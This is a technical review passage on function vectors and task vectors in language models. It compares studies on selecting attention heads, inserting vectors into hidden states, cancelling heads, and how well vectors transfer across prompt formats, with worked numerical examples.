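Todd and colleagues produce one vector for each task, so they cannot say what any single demonstration contributes. Wang and colleagues drop the averaging and sum the selected heads' outputs for one prompt $p$:

$$v(p) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} a(p)$$

The separate head outputs that make up this vector all occurred in an actual run. But the vector can also include information the heads read from the query, just as the hidden-state task vector retains some information from its dummy query.

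To separate the demonstrations, Wang and colleagues block attention so that the last token can attend only to demonstration $i$ and the query. They sum the heads' outputs under this restriction and call the result $v_i$. They then ask whether a weighted sum of these vectors reproduces the full one:

$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Wang and colleagues fit one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so $w_3$ describes the third position rather than any particular word pair. For prompts with three, five or ten demonstrations, the rebuilt vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The fit accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance on average. When they inserted the rebuilt vector into zero-shot prompts, it recovered most of the full vector's accuracy.

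Some of this agreement follows from how attention works, because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If those value vectors stayed fixed and the last token attended only to demonstrations, each head's full output would be exactly a weighted average of its outputs for single demonstrations, with weights given by that head's attention to each demonstration. Those weights could differ between heads and prompts. The new finding is that one weight per position works reasonably well for all the heads and prompts together. A part common to all the $v_i$ could also raise the cosine, but Wang and colleagues' test against a null hypothesis indicates that the fit is not trivial.

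Even when the linear fit is good, a demonstration's share in the vector depends on the other demonstrations in the prompt. In an ordinary run, later demonstrations can attend to earlier ones. When Wang and colleagues blocked this attention, the linear fit still held, but the weights could shift substantially.

Some demonstrations fit more than one task. If the task is to capitalise the first letter, "Paris → Paris" could also be an example of copying, while "fish → Fish" could not. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for each unambiguous one, and the selected heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This happened even when the demonstrations could not attend to one another, so each one's representation must contain some information about how ambiguous it is. Wang and colleagues traced the preference to the demonstrations' keys, the vectors that determine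 how much attention a token attracts. When they replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared.

Attention between demonstrations strengthened the preference, lowering evenness by an average of 0.08 to 0.15 on a measure where 1 means equal attention to every demonstration. In prompts without ambiguity, evenness stayed above 0.95, and the heads mainly favoured later demonstrations. Wang and colleagues also varied the attention weights and the value vectors separately. Changes to the attention weights improved the vector's zero-shot accuracy most consistently.

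Averaging over prompts is thus a reasonable simplification when all the demonstrations are clear. If some are ambiguous, the average mixes vectors that specify the task well with others that specify it poorly, and a per-prompt vector is more informative. The accuracies from the two approaches are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues report the best result over several layers and strengths, while Todd and colleagues add the vector at a fixed depth without rescaling it.

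### Selecting heads by unusual output

Adler and colleagues select heads without scrambled prompts or patching. They start by predicting what a head would write at a given type of token in ordinary text. For a token type $s$, such as a colon, the prediction is

$$\hat z_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, v_t$$

where $P_{st}$ is the average share of attention that tokens of type $s$ pay to tokens of type $t$, and $v_t$ is the typical value vector for type $t$. They call this a mean-field prediction, because it replaces the details of each context with averages. Their task prompts end in a colon, as in "hot: cold, fast:". They take the head's average output $z$ at the final colon and subtract the prediction:

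$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task prompts}}[z] - \hat z_{\text{colon}}$$

The heads with the longest $r$ are those whose output differs most from the usual output for a colon. Adler and colleagues select these heads and insert the differences $r$ instead of the raw average outputs. Both the selection and the arithmetic differ from those of Todd and colleagues, and Adler and colleagues test the two changes separately.

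The comparison covered six tasks on Gemma-2-2B and GPT-J, using 20 word pairs to extract each vector and 40 others to test it, over three random splits. Selecting heads by their deviation gave zero-shot accuracy comparable to selecting them by causal effect. The confidence intervals are roughly 3 to 9 percentage points on either side, so the methods could still differ noticeably on an individual task. Between 7 and 10 of the ten selected heads were the same across splits, which shows that the choice is stable when the word pairs change but does not measure agreement with the causal selection.

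The new method takes much less computation because it needs one run per task prompt, rather than one for each combination of head and prompt. It also requires the averages from ordinary text, which Adler and colleagues estimated from 1.5 to 2 million tokens in their main experiments and can reuse for every task. Because the ranking uses prompts from one task, a head like C in the invented example could qualify for antonyms but not for translation.

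However, a long $r$ shows only that a head is doing something unusual, not that it helps produce the answer. Prompts made of word pairs are unusual text, so a head that responds to their repetitive layout could have a long $r$ whatever the task. Subtracting a prediction based on ordinary text would not remove that response. When Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by a related score on ordinary text, the top twenty included induction heads but also five heads that mainly pass on token positions. The comparable accuracy suggests that any such heads do little harm when included in the sum.

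### Heads that suppress the right answer

A selection that ignores direction can also pick up heads that work against the answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. In one family of tasks, the label depended on a comparison, such as whether the digits' sum exceeded 7. In the other, it depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

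Wang first shortlisted 20 to 30 heads for each model and family, mostly heads whose direct contribution to the right label depended on the labels in the demonstrations. Wang then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to measure how much of the change in the model's preference each head produced through its direct route to the output. A head is a "writer" if it contributed at least 5% in the right direction and a "canceller" if it contributed at least 5% in the wrong direction. Wang counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six combinations of model and family, with some heads appearing in both families.

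The heads had the same roles on 500 new prompts per combination. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on the comparison rules, removing the cancellers raised the odds of the right label over the wrong one by about a third, while removing the writers lowered them by about a fifth. Removing both groups left the odds almost unchanged, so an experimenter who tested only the whole set might have concluded that these heads have no effect.

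However, even before any heads were removed, the models chose the right label only 54.6 to 60.8% of the time, and guessing would give about half. The results also depend on how a head is removed. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages instead of zero, accuracy on the divisibility rules rose in all three models, although the average log-odds of the right label fell. The evidence for opposing groups is therefore stronger for average log-odds than for accuracy.

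The same heads can change role between tasks. In Pythia-410M, the cancellers from the comparison rules also suppressed the right answer when the task was naming capital cities, but as a group they supported it on antonyms. This makes the second version of the invented example realistic, in which head C helps with antonyms, hurts translation, and still has a high enough average to be selected.

We don't yet know how many cancellers a head-sum function vector contains. Todd and colleagues rank heads by signed effect, so they should not select a head that lowers the right answer's probability on average. Wang selected heads differently and notes that the overlap between the two selections has not been tested. Ranking by size alone is more likely to include cancellers. When Wang ranked heads by the absolute size of their effect, the top-twenty lists for the comparison rules contained 9 of the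 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. The lists for the divisibility rules contained 1 of 13 cancellers and 16 of 27 writers. Adler and colleagues also ignore direction in their ranking, although they measure a different quantity.

The effect of adding writer and canceller heads together depends on whether the vector comes from one prompt or from many. Suppose that on one prompt a writer's output has two components, +3 towards the right answer and +2 in another direction that later layers use, while a canceller's output has −2 and +2 in the same directions. When the outputs are added, the components along the answer direction mostly cancel, leaving +1, and the others add up to +4. Dropping the canceller would triple the push towards the answer but halve the other component, so the vector's overall effect on the model could become stronger or weaker.

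Averaging over many prompts removes most of each head's push before the heads are added. A writer pushes towards A when A is right and towards B when B is right, so if both are equally common, its average push is close to zero. The same is true of a canceller. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, where replacing the cancellers' outputs with their averages improved the model's preference for the right label in all six cases, and did so more than deleting the outputs in four of them. The suppression must therefore come mainly from what these heads write on individual prompts, which the averaging by Todd and colleagues would largely remove. Opposing heads are thus a more direct concern for per-prompt vectors, like those of Wang and colleagues, than for the original task averages.

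## Inserting the vector into another prompt

Two results for GPT-J appear to contradict each other on how well a hidden state carries a task. When Hendel and colleagues inserted a single hidden state into prompts without demonstrations, the model named 72% of capital cities correctly, compared with 80% after demonstrations and 19% with neither. On antonyms, too, the inserted state kept nearly nine-tenths of the accuracy achieved with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues also took hidden states from the last token of GPT-J's prompts, but inserted their average. Accuracy was only 9.5% over six tasks that included capitals and antonyms, compared with 57.5% when they inserted the sum of ten attention heads' outputs.

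The two experiments differ in at least six ways.

| Choice | Hendel and colleagues | Todd and colleagues, average hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Replace the state at the last token | Add to the state at the last token |
| Layer | The most accurate one on a development set | Layer 9 of 28 |
| Source | One prompt | An average over many prompts |
| Query in the source | A dummy query | Many different queries |
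| Tasks | 18, including letters and lists; prompts end in an arrow | Six word tasks; prompts end in "A:" |
| Test queries | All | Only those the model gets right after ten demonstrations |

### Which differences could explain the gap

Filtering the test queries can't explain it, because removing the queries that GPT-J gets wrong even with demonstrations should raise the score of the average state. On the capital-city task, the model gets 80 of 100 queries right with demonstrations and 72 with the inserted state. Even if those 72 included all 20 queries that it misses with demonstrations, filtering would leave 52 correct answers out of 80, which would lower the score only from 72% to 65%.

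Averaging and the choice of query probably favour the average state as well, since averaging dilutes the trace of any one query.

The choice of test words may matter more, and for antonyms it might account for most of the difference. On that task, the average state reached 24.3% at layer 12, not far below the 29.6% that Saglam and colleagues got from the hidden-state task vector with a broader list of antonyms.

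An average hidden state taken after layer 9 contains only what the model has computed by that point, and some of the task information may arrive later. The head sum can contain this later information even when the experimenters add it at layer 9, because the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected include one in layer 12 and one in layer 24. Task information arriving after layer 9 would also fit the better result that Jorgensen and colleagues got from plain averages at layer 15.

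The remaining difference is whether the vector replaces the hidden state or is added to it, and neither paper varies this while holding the other choices fixed. A direct test would insert the same set of GPT-J states both ways at every layer and score the same queries each time.

Two studies each tested the hidden-state task vector and the head-sum function vector under the same conditions. The two vectors scored within six points of each other in both the antonym test by Saglam and colleagues and the seven-dataset comparison by Yang, Cho and colleagues. Todd and colleagues found a gap of 48 points. The smaller gaps suggest that the average hidden state Todd and colleagues used did poorly largely because of where and how they inserted it, not because hidden states lack task information.

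### Replacing a state and adding to one

Both operations are special cases of one formula. If $h$ is the hidden state in the new prompt and $v$ is the vector, the model continues from

$$h' = \beta h + \alpha v$$

Replacement sets $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. Addition sets $\beta = 1$ and leaves the strength $\alpha$ free.

Replacing the hidden state removes everything the new prompt had put at that position. Hendel and colleagues note that the token after the query could be anything, because the inserted state overrides it. Adding a vector keeps the old state, so adding a full hidden state duplicates whatever the two states have in common.

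In an invented example, the shared part has size 10 in every state, and demonstrations add a task part of size 1. The selected heads write only 2 of the 10 units of the shared part, but 0.8 of the task part.

| Insertion into a zero-shot state | Shared part | Task part | Task to shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with the full state | 10 | 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Add the full state | 20 | 1 | 1 to 20 |
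| Add five times the full state | 60 | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Subtract the shared part, then add | 10 | 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Subtract the shared part, then add five times | 10 | 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Add the head sum | 12 | 0.8 | 1 to 15 |

The ratio matters because a typical model normalises each hidden state, scaling it to a standard size, before its attention heads use it. If the two parts are at right angles, the task part makes up $1/\sqrt{10^2+1^2}$, or about 0.10, of the normalised state after replacement, and $1/\sqrt{20^2+1^2}$, or about 0.05, after addition. Adding the full state therefore gives the later layers about half the task signal that replacement does, even though the vector contains just as much task information.

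Turning up the strength only partly solves the problem. With strength $\alpha$, adding the full state gives a ratio of

$$\frac{\alpha}{10 + 10\alpha}$$

which rises towards 1 to 10 but never reaches it. With the shared part subtracted, the ratio is $\alpha/10$ and has no upper limit. A sweep over strengths can therefore help a mean-difference vector much more than a plain average. However, a very strong task part could produce a state that the later layers have never had to process.

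Insertion also affects information about the query. Suppose the zero-shot state also has a part of size 2 due to the word "fast". Replacement deletes this part. Addition keeps it, but if the added vector is five times a full state, the result has 60 units of the shared part and 2 units of query information. Subtraction also avoids this problem, because it leaves the shared part at 10.

A head sum avoids most of the duplication, but it still includes whatever the selected heads write on every prompt. Adler and colleagues tested head sums in Gemma-2-2B with and without subtracting their mean-field prediction of each head's usual output, which gives some evidence on whether including that output matters. For heads selected by average indirect effect, subtraction raised mean accuracy over six tasks from 0.38 to 0.58. On past tenses, accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.87. For heads selected by how far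 their output deviated from the prediction, subtraction lowered the mean slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. Subtraction also changes a vector's length, and they used the same strength for all vectors, so some of these differences may come from length.

Dilution probably doesn't fully explain why the average state did so badly in GPT-J. The same kind of average did well on prompts with scrambled answers, even though addition doubles the shared part there too. A weak task signal may be enough for those prompts, whereas in a zero-shot prompt the vector also has to specify what kind of answer to give.

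### Why an added vector stops working in late layers

The layer also determines how much computation remains after the insertion. Todd and colleagues added head-sum function vectors at each layer in turn and found that they worked best in the early and middle layers. Accuracy fell sharply towards zero about two-thirds of the way through the models. The drop came at around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, and after layer 48 of 80 in the 70B model, where it was steeper.

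This would be surprising if the vector simply raised the scores of the right answers, because the last layers would then pass that change on at least as well as the middle ones. Todd and colleagues argue that the vector instead triggers a computation in the layers that follow. They support this with a short proof about antonyms. If adding $v$ turned the representation of "big" directly into that of "small", and also turned "small" into "big", then

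$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so the vector would have to be zero. A fixed vector can still produce both answers if later layers combine it with the query nonlinearly.

Longer cycles lead to the same conclusion. With a "next item" vector inserted at layer 9, GPT-J output "Monday" for "Sunday" and "January" for "December". Without the vector, it repeated the query. With a "previous item" vector, it output "Saturday" and "November" for the same two queries. These are selected examples, and GPT-J can give the next item for some queries without a vector, as it did when it output "Tuesday" for "Monday".

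The vector has to be inserted early enough for later layers to use it, so the best layer for insertion may not be the layer where the model forms the vector. If a vector fails at layer 25, it may still contain the right information, but there may be too few layers left to use it.

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applies the method to models that take images as well as text, reports a similar dependence on depth, with zero-shot accuracy peaking when the vector is inserted at an intermediate layer, around layer 19. Accuracy also peaks with 6 to 12 heads and then declines, which the paper attributes to noise from less informative heads. But each extra head can also increase the vector's norm, so the decline might be partly due to a stronger insertion.

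### Inserting at several layers or tokens

A head-sum function vector combines head outputs from different layers and is added at a single layer. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that each layer adds to the same running sum, so nearby layers share a common vector space. They cite earlier work in which swapping adjacent layers of a model changed little. This argument is reasonable for layers 8 and 9, but weaker for moving an output from layer 24 to layer 9.

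The alternative is to add each head's average output in the layer where that head normally writes:

$$h'_k = h_k + \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A},\ \ell=k} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The sum at layer $k$ includes only that layer's selected heads. This spreads the vector over several layers, so the experimenter no longer has to choose a single layer.

In GPT-J, this worked about as well as the best single-layer insertion on most of six tasks. With zero-shot prompts, it did worse on English-to-French translation and better on past tenses. With scrambled prompts, the two approaches matched on every task. Moving the heads' outputs to one layer therefore reduces performance only slightly in this model, at least when that layer is well chosen.

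Adler and colleagues found a larger difference. Across 72 matched results, inserting each head's vector separately gave a mean accuracy of 0.570, compared with 0.442 for inserting the sum at one layer. The separate vectors had a strength of 10, so the improvement could come from the strength as well as from the layers. The insertion method did not change how the methods of selecting heads compared with each other, but a reader comparing accuracies from papers that insert vectors differently might wrongly credit the difference to the vectors.

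The number of tokens that receive the vector also matters. For one-word answers, Todd and colleagues add it only at the last token of the prompt. When GPT-J continues a sentence, they add it again at every token the model generates. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed a sentence about the meaning of "knight" with "chevalier" and then continued in French. Todd and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the vector captures more than the word-translation task in the demonstrations. Repeated insertion could also explain the result, since it pushes the model towards French at each new token. Once the text contains some French, the model is also more likely to continue in French even without the vector. Inserting the vector only once and comparing the continuations would help separate these explanations.

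### Four methods on the same small models

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a task vector found in a model by one method is also found by another. They used small transformers that they trained from scratch. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear function, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. The main model had three layers and hidden states of 64 numbers.

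They compared four methods:

1. Replace the hidden state with one from a prompt with demonstrations.
2. Add the difference between the states with and without demonstrations.
3. Add the principal direction of that difference and rescale the result.
4. Replace the state with a weighted mix of the two states, with learned weights for each layer.

The learned mix is the formula $\beta h + \alpha v$ with both strengths trained.

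They trained separate models on three prompt formats. One format began with a special marker, followed by alternating inputs and outputs. The other two put an arrow between each input and its output, as Hendel and colleagues do, and one of these also began with a marker. In the format without arrows, all four methods recovered some information about the task. The first method had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. In the two formats with arrows, no method did noticeably better than random.

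The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the first two methods are the same operation in the format that worked. The marker comes first and can attend only to itself, so its zero-shot state $c$ is the same for every query. If $h$ is the state from the demonstrations, the second method gives

$$c + (h - c) = h$$

which is exactly what the first method inserts. These two methods could not have disagreed. The other two provide more of a test, though the learned mix did slightly worse, perhaps because of its starting weights.

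However, when Yang, Lin and colleagues computed the principal direction over all layers together, which is closer to the original method for in-context vectors, performance was nearly random. So whether a method detects a task vector can depend on its details, even in a model where several other methods succeed.

Insertion probably failed in the arrow formats because the hidden states at the arrows held little task information; they looked nearly identical for different tasks. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that large language models learn from ordinary text what an arrow means and use its position to summarise the task. A small model that always receives inputs and outputs in fixed positions doesn't need an arrow for this.

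These results don't settle the disagreement over GPT-J, because the small models process numbers instead of words and the comparison does not include a head sum. The results do suggest checking whether the source states differ between tasks at all before attributing a failed insertion to the operation.

### Choosing and reporting the settings

To repeat an insertion, a researcher needs to know the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, what the experimenters subtracted from the vector, which layers they read from and wrote to, and which tokens received the vector. For longer answers, the researcher also needs to know which generated tokens received it.

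The multiplier alone is a poor measure of how strongly an inserted vector changes a hidden state. With a multiplier of 5, a vector of length 2 changes a hidden state of length 100 by a tenth of its length, while a vector of length 20 changes it by its full length. Reporting the length of the scaled vector relative to the hidden state would make strengths easier to compare across models and methods.

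Papers should also report how they chose the settings, because trying many and keeping the best can inflate accuracy. Suppose a vector's true accuracy is 50% at every combination of ten layers and five strengths. With 100 test queries, chance would typically move each measured accuracy by about five points. If the 50 results were independent, the best would average about 61%. In practice, the results tend to rise and fall together because they all use the same queries, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

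The inflation is much worse if an experimenter picks the best setting separately for each query. If each of ten settings has an independent 10% chance of producing the right answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A vector that is right only 10% of the time at any one setting would appear to work on most queries.

Hendel and colleagues choose the layer on a development set, which prevents this kind of inflation as long as the test queries are separate. Todd and colleagues use a fixed depth of about one-third because they found it works well, and they publish the accuracy at other layers. Wang and colleagues insert each per-prompt vector at several strengths and at layers from the input up to about a third of the model's depth. They describe this sweep as a robust measure of how well the vector captures the task. The sweep can show that some setting works,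 but its best result overstates the accuracy to expect at a setting chosen in advance.

Adler and colleagues run one sweep and use the same layer and strength for every method, so that tuning favours none of them. Every method gets the same number of attempts, but a shared setting can still suit some vectors better than others. In Gemma-2-2B, the heads they selected by causal effect were in layers 12 to 15, and those selected by deviation were mostly in layers 6 to 9, so a single insertion layer might be close to ideal for one group and poor for the other. Tuning each method separately, with the same number of settings and on separate development queries, would avoid both problems.

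If a paper reports only the error at the layers chosen by a sweep, it can also hide the lack of a consistent best layer. Yang, Lin and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest error for each task. In their models with five or six layers, the choice varied, and the averaged performance at any one layer was close to random. Reporting the accuracy at every layer and strength would reveal this, and would also show whether a vector works over a broad range of settings or only at one.

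## Changing the format, the wording or the instructions

A prompt can present the same task in many forms. It might list antonym pairs, set them as multiple-choice questions, show them in French, or ask for the opposite of a word. If the model represents the task in the same way each time, the form should matter little. The published results appear to conflict. Todd and colleagues describe function vectors as robust to changes in the prompt, but Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that a relation's vector from open-ended prompts is nearly orthogonal to its vector from multiple-choice prompts.

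Todd and colleagues took a vector from one layout and tested whether it still worked in others. Opiełka and colleagues took a separate vector from each layout, compared the vectors' directions and also tested their effects. A vector can work in a layout even if a vector taken from that layout would be very different.

### One vector in many templates

Todd and colleagues tested their head-sum function vectors on 20 further prompt templates, which varied the prefixes and the separators between inputs and answers. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J answered 40.0% of zero-shot prompts correctly with the vector and 6.2% without it. On prompts with scrambled answers, it was correct 76.2% of the time with the vector and 32.3% without it.

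They call this similar to performance in the original template, but it is about 15 to 18 points lower. The results also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points on zero-shot prompts, so a vector can evidently lose much of its effect in a new template.

They also tested the antonym vector in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Across five such sentences, accuracy with the vector ranged from 46.0% to 67.7%, compared with 48.2% for the same task in the original zero-shot layout. One sentence read "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", and with the vector GPT-J still gave the antonym 52.7% of the time.

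The test was generous because the antonym could appear anywhere in the first five generated tokens and the experimenters added the vector again at each one. But accuracy was near zero without the vector, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These tests are good evidence that a vector from one open-ended layout works in other open-ended text, though they don't show that the model would form the same vector when processing that text.

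### The same relation in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues studied seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, a word's category (apple → fruit) and a cause's effect (rain → wet). They presented each relation in three formats, with 50 prompts per format: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English with four options. They ran all 1,050 prompts on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

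They chose the heads for their function vectors by average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues do, but averaged the effect over all three formats. To compare directions, they then summed the selected heads' outputs separately for each prompt. They used five heads in Llama 3.1 70B but only one in each of the two smaller models, so the "vector" in those models is a single head's output.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same type (open-ended or multiple-choice) had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The format therefore affected the vector's direction much more than the relation did.

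The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own cluster when Opiełka and colleagues removed the letters and had the model write out the chosen word after "Response:". The original multiple-choice prompts ask for a letter and end in an opening bracket, whereas the open-ended ones ask for a word and end in "A:". The vector comes from the last token, so this difference alone might have separated the formats.

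Opiełka and colleagues also isolated three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. These heads' outputs grouped by relation within multiple-choice prompts, but outputs for the same relation were again nearly orthogonal between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts. They conclude that the heads encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" and have no format-independent representation of antonyms that a linear method could find.

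### Why the cosines are hard to interpret

The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It depends on the whole vectors, including any part that has nothing to do with the task. Suppose the antonym and translation vectors share a part $s$ of length 10 and have task parts of length 1, with all three parts at right angles. Their cosine is

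$$\frac{10^2 + 0}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

The vectors look almost identical, although their task parts have nothing in common. Subtracting $s$ from both would bring the cosine down to 0.

Nobody knows $s$ exactly, so researchers estimate it by averaging the vectors over many tasks, then subtract the average from each vector. This is called centring. The average also contains a little of each task part, so centring subtracts some of that too. If $n$ tasks have task parts of equal length at right angles to one another, the cosine between any two after centring is $-1/(n-1)$, or about −0.17 for seven tasks. For two tasks it is always −1, so centring on a single pair of vectors is useless.

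Cosines can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose each format contributes its own part of length 3, at right angles to that of any other format, and each relation contributes a part of length 1 that is exactly the same in every format. If the parts for different relations are also at right angles, then

$$\text{same format, different relation: } \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.90$$

$$\text{same relation, different format: } \frac{1}{9+1} = 0.10$$

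This is roughly the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. The invented vectors produce it even though they contain a representation of each relation that is fully independent of format, because the format part is larger and obscures that representation.

Opiełka and colleagues calculate their cosines from the raw head outputs. The example shows that a shared representation of a relation need not show up in this cosine, although they argue that it should. Their results are compatible with relation parts that agree completely across formats or don't agree at all. To distinguish these possibilities, one could average the vectors over the seven relations within each format, subtract that format's average and compare what remains. In the invented example, this would raise the cosine for the same relation in two formats from 0.10 to 1.

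One of their own experiments suggests that the formats do share something. In Llama 3.1 70B, they patched each head's average output from one format into corrupted prompts in another. The table gives the strongest head's average indirect effect and how many of the top five heads were among the five used for function vectors.

| Output taken from | Patched into | Largest effect | Function-vector heads in top five |
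|---|---|---|---|
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple-choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 | 3 |
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple-choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 | 4 |
| English, open-ended | Multiple-choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French, open-ended | Multiple-choice | 0.01 | 1 |

Patching one head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. The later layers can evidently use that output to find a word, even though it points in a different direction from usual. Patching into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, perhaps because, besides identifying the relation, the model must compare the options and find the matching letter.

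### Selecting heads for the relation instead of the effect

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares how a system groups its inputs with how an experimenter would group them. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts $p$ and $q$, about 550,000 pairs in all. They marked each pair with 1 if both prompts show the same relation and 0 otherwise. The head's score is the correlation between the two lists:

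$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\Big(\cos\big(a_{\ell j}(p), a_{\ell j}(q)\big),\; \mathbf{1}[\text{same relation}]\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. This selection does not test whether a head affects the answer.

The score uses ranks, so a part common to all prompts has little effect on it, since such a part tends to raise all the cosines together. A large format part lowers the score much more. In the invented example, the head would score badly because pairs with the same format but different relations would rank above pairs with the same relation but different formats. The method therefore finds heads whose format part is small, and it can miss a head that writes the same relation part in every format alongside a larger format part.

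Most of the heads it found did not have large causal effects. The top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any model. The top 20 sets shared one head in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B, four in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in Qwen 2.5 72B. Still, the two properties are somewhat related. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 sets shared 28 heads, whereas two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about 10.

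The concept vectors grouped prompts by relation across formats but still contained some information about the format. Their average cosine similarity within a prompt type was 0.55, compared with 0.90 for function vectors.

### Strong effects in one format or steadier effects in several

Opiełka and colleagues averaged each head's output over 50 prompts per format to get one function vector and one concept vector for each relation and format. To compare the vectors' effects, they built ambiguous prompts with three demonstrations of a relation such as antonyms, then two English-to-French translations, then a query. Models usually continued with a translation. They then added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured how much the probability of that relation's answer rose.

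For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The antonym vectors changed these probabilities.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 points, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
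| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet. The function vector from French prompts therefore produced the right relation in the wrong language, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model write a bracket. In the wider results, function vectors had larger effects when they came from English open-ended prompts like the test prompts, and often much smaller effects when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the prompts they came from.

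In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts, so the leaked language is not specifically French. The vector apparently conveys something like "answer in a foreign language", and the test prompt determines which one, since French is the only foreign language in it. In the smaller models the effect was negligible.

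With concept vectors, the output language also depends on the prompt, and the vectors themselves don't seem to encode one. In a variant of the test, Opiełka and colleagues showed the model Spanish antonyms followed by Spanish-to-English translations. A concept vector from English prompts then moved the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo".

We would expect these leaks if a function vector contains a large format component, because adding the vector adds that component too. Subtracting each format's average vector across relations might therefore remove the bracket and the French while keeping the relation. If so, the advantage of concept vectors in unfamiliar formats would come partly from not having subtracted this average from the function vectors, rather than from a different mechanism.

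Opiełka and colleagues also compared the model's full next-token probabilities after steering with vectors from different formats. Concept vectors gave more consistent probabilities than function vectors. But a vector with no effect would be perfectly consistent on this measure, so the weaker effects of concept vectors explain some of the difference. They can't explain all of it, since the concept vectors in the "salty" example raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from.

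Concept vectors were more stable, but they had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. In the ambiguous prompts, three demonstrations had already shown the relation, and the vector only had to strengthen it against a competing one. So a concept vector is not enough to start a task on its own. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation that other heads then carry out, or may belong to a separate backup route, but their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

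### Rewording a prompt that names the task

Nadaf tested transfer between templates on a much larger scale, but with a different kind of vector. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, extracted a mean-difference vector from each template, and tested it in the seven other templates for the same task. This gives 56 combinations per task, or 4,032 across all 12 tasks and six models with seven to nine billion parameters.

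The vectors transferred to other templates with little loss. In base Llama-3.1-8B, nine of the tasks had templates whose vectors worked reasonably well in their original template. For these tasks, accuracy averaged 60.6% in the original template and 56.5% in the others. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.4% on antonyms and also rose slightly on plurals. It fell the most on English-to-Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%, mainly because a few of that task's templates produced weak vectors.

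Nadaf grouped the templates into four styles: natural sentences, symbolic notation, questions and formal statements. In all six models, the vectors transferred between styles as well as they did within a style. Nadaf therefore describes them as an abstract instruction that does not depend on template style.

These formats vary less than they seem to. All the templates are in English, leave the answer open and name the task, so the vector may only have to make the model do the task the prompt already names. If so, a vector from another task might also help, and inserting one would be a useful control.

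Nadaf's results are compatible with those of Opiełka and colleagues. A multiple-choice prompt changes what the model has to output and the steps needed to produce it, whereas Nadaf's templates change only the wording around a single blank. The vectors also differ. Nadaf subtracts a zero-shot average from the same template, which removes much of what the template contributes, while Opiełka and colleagues sum raw head outputs, which retain that contribution.

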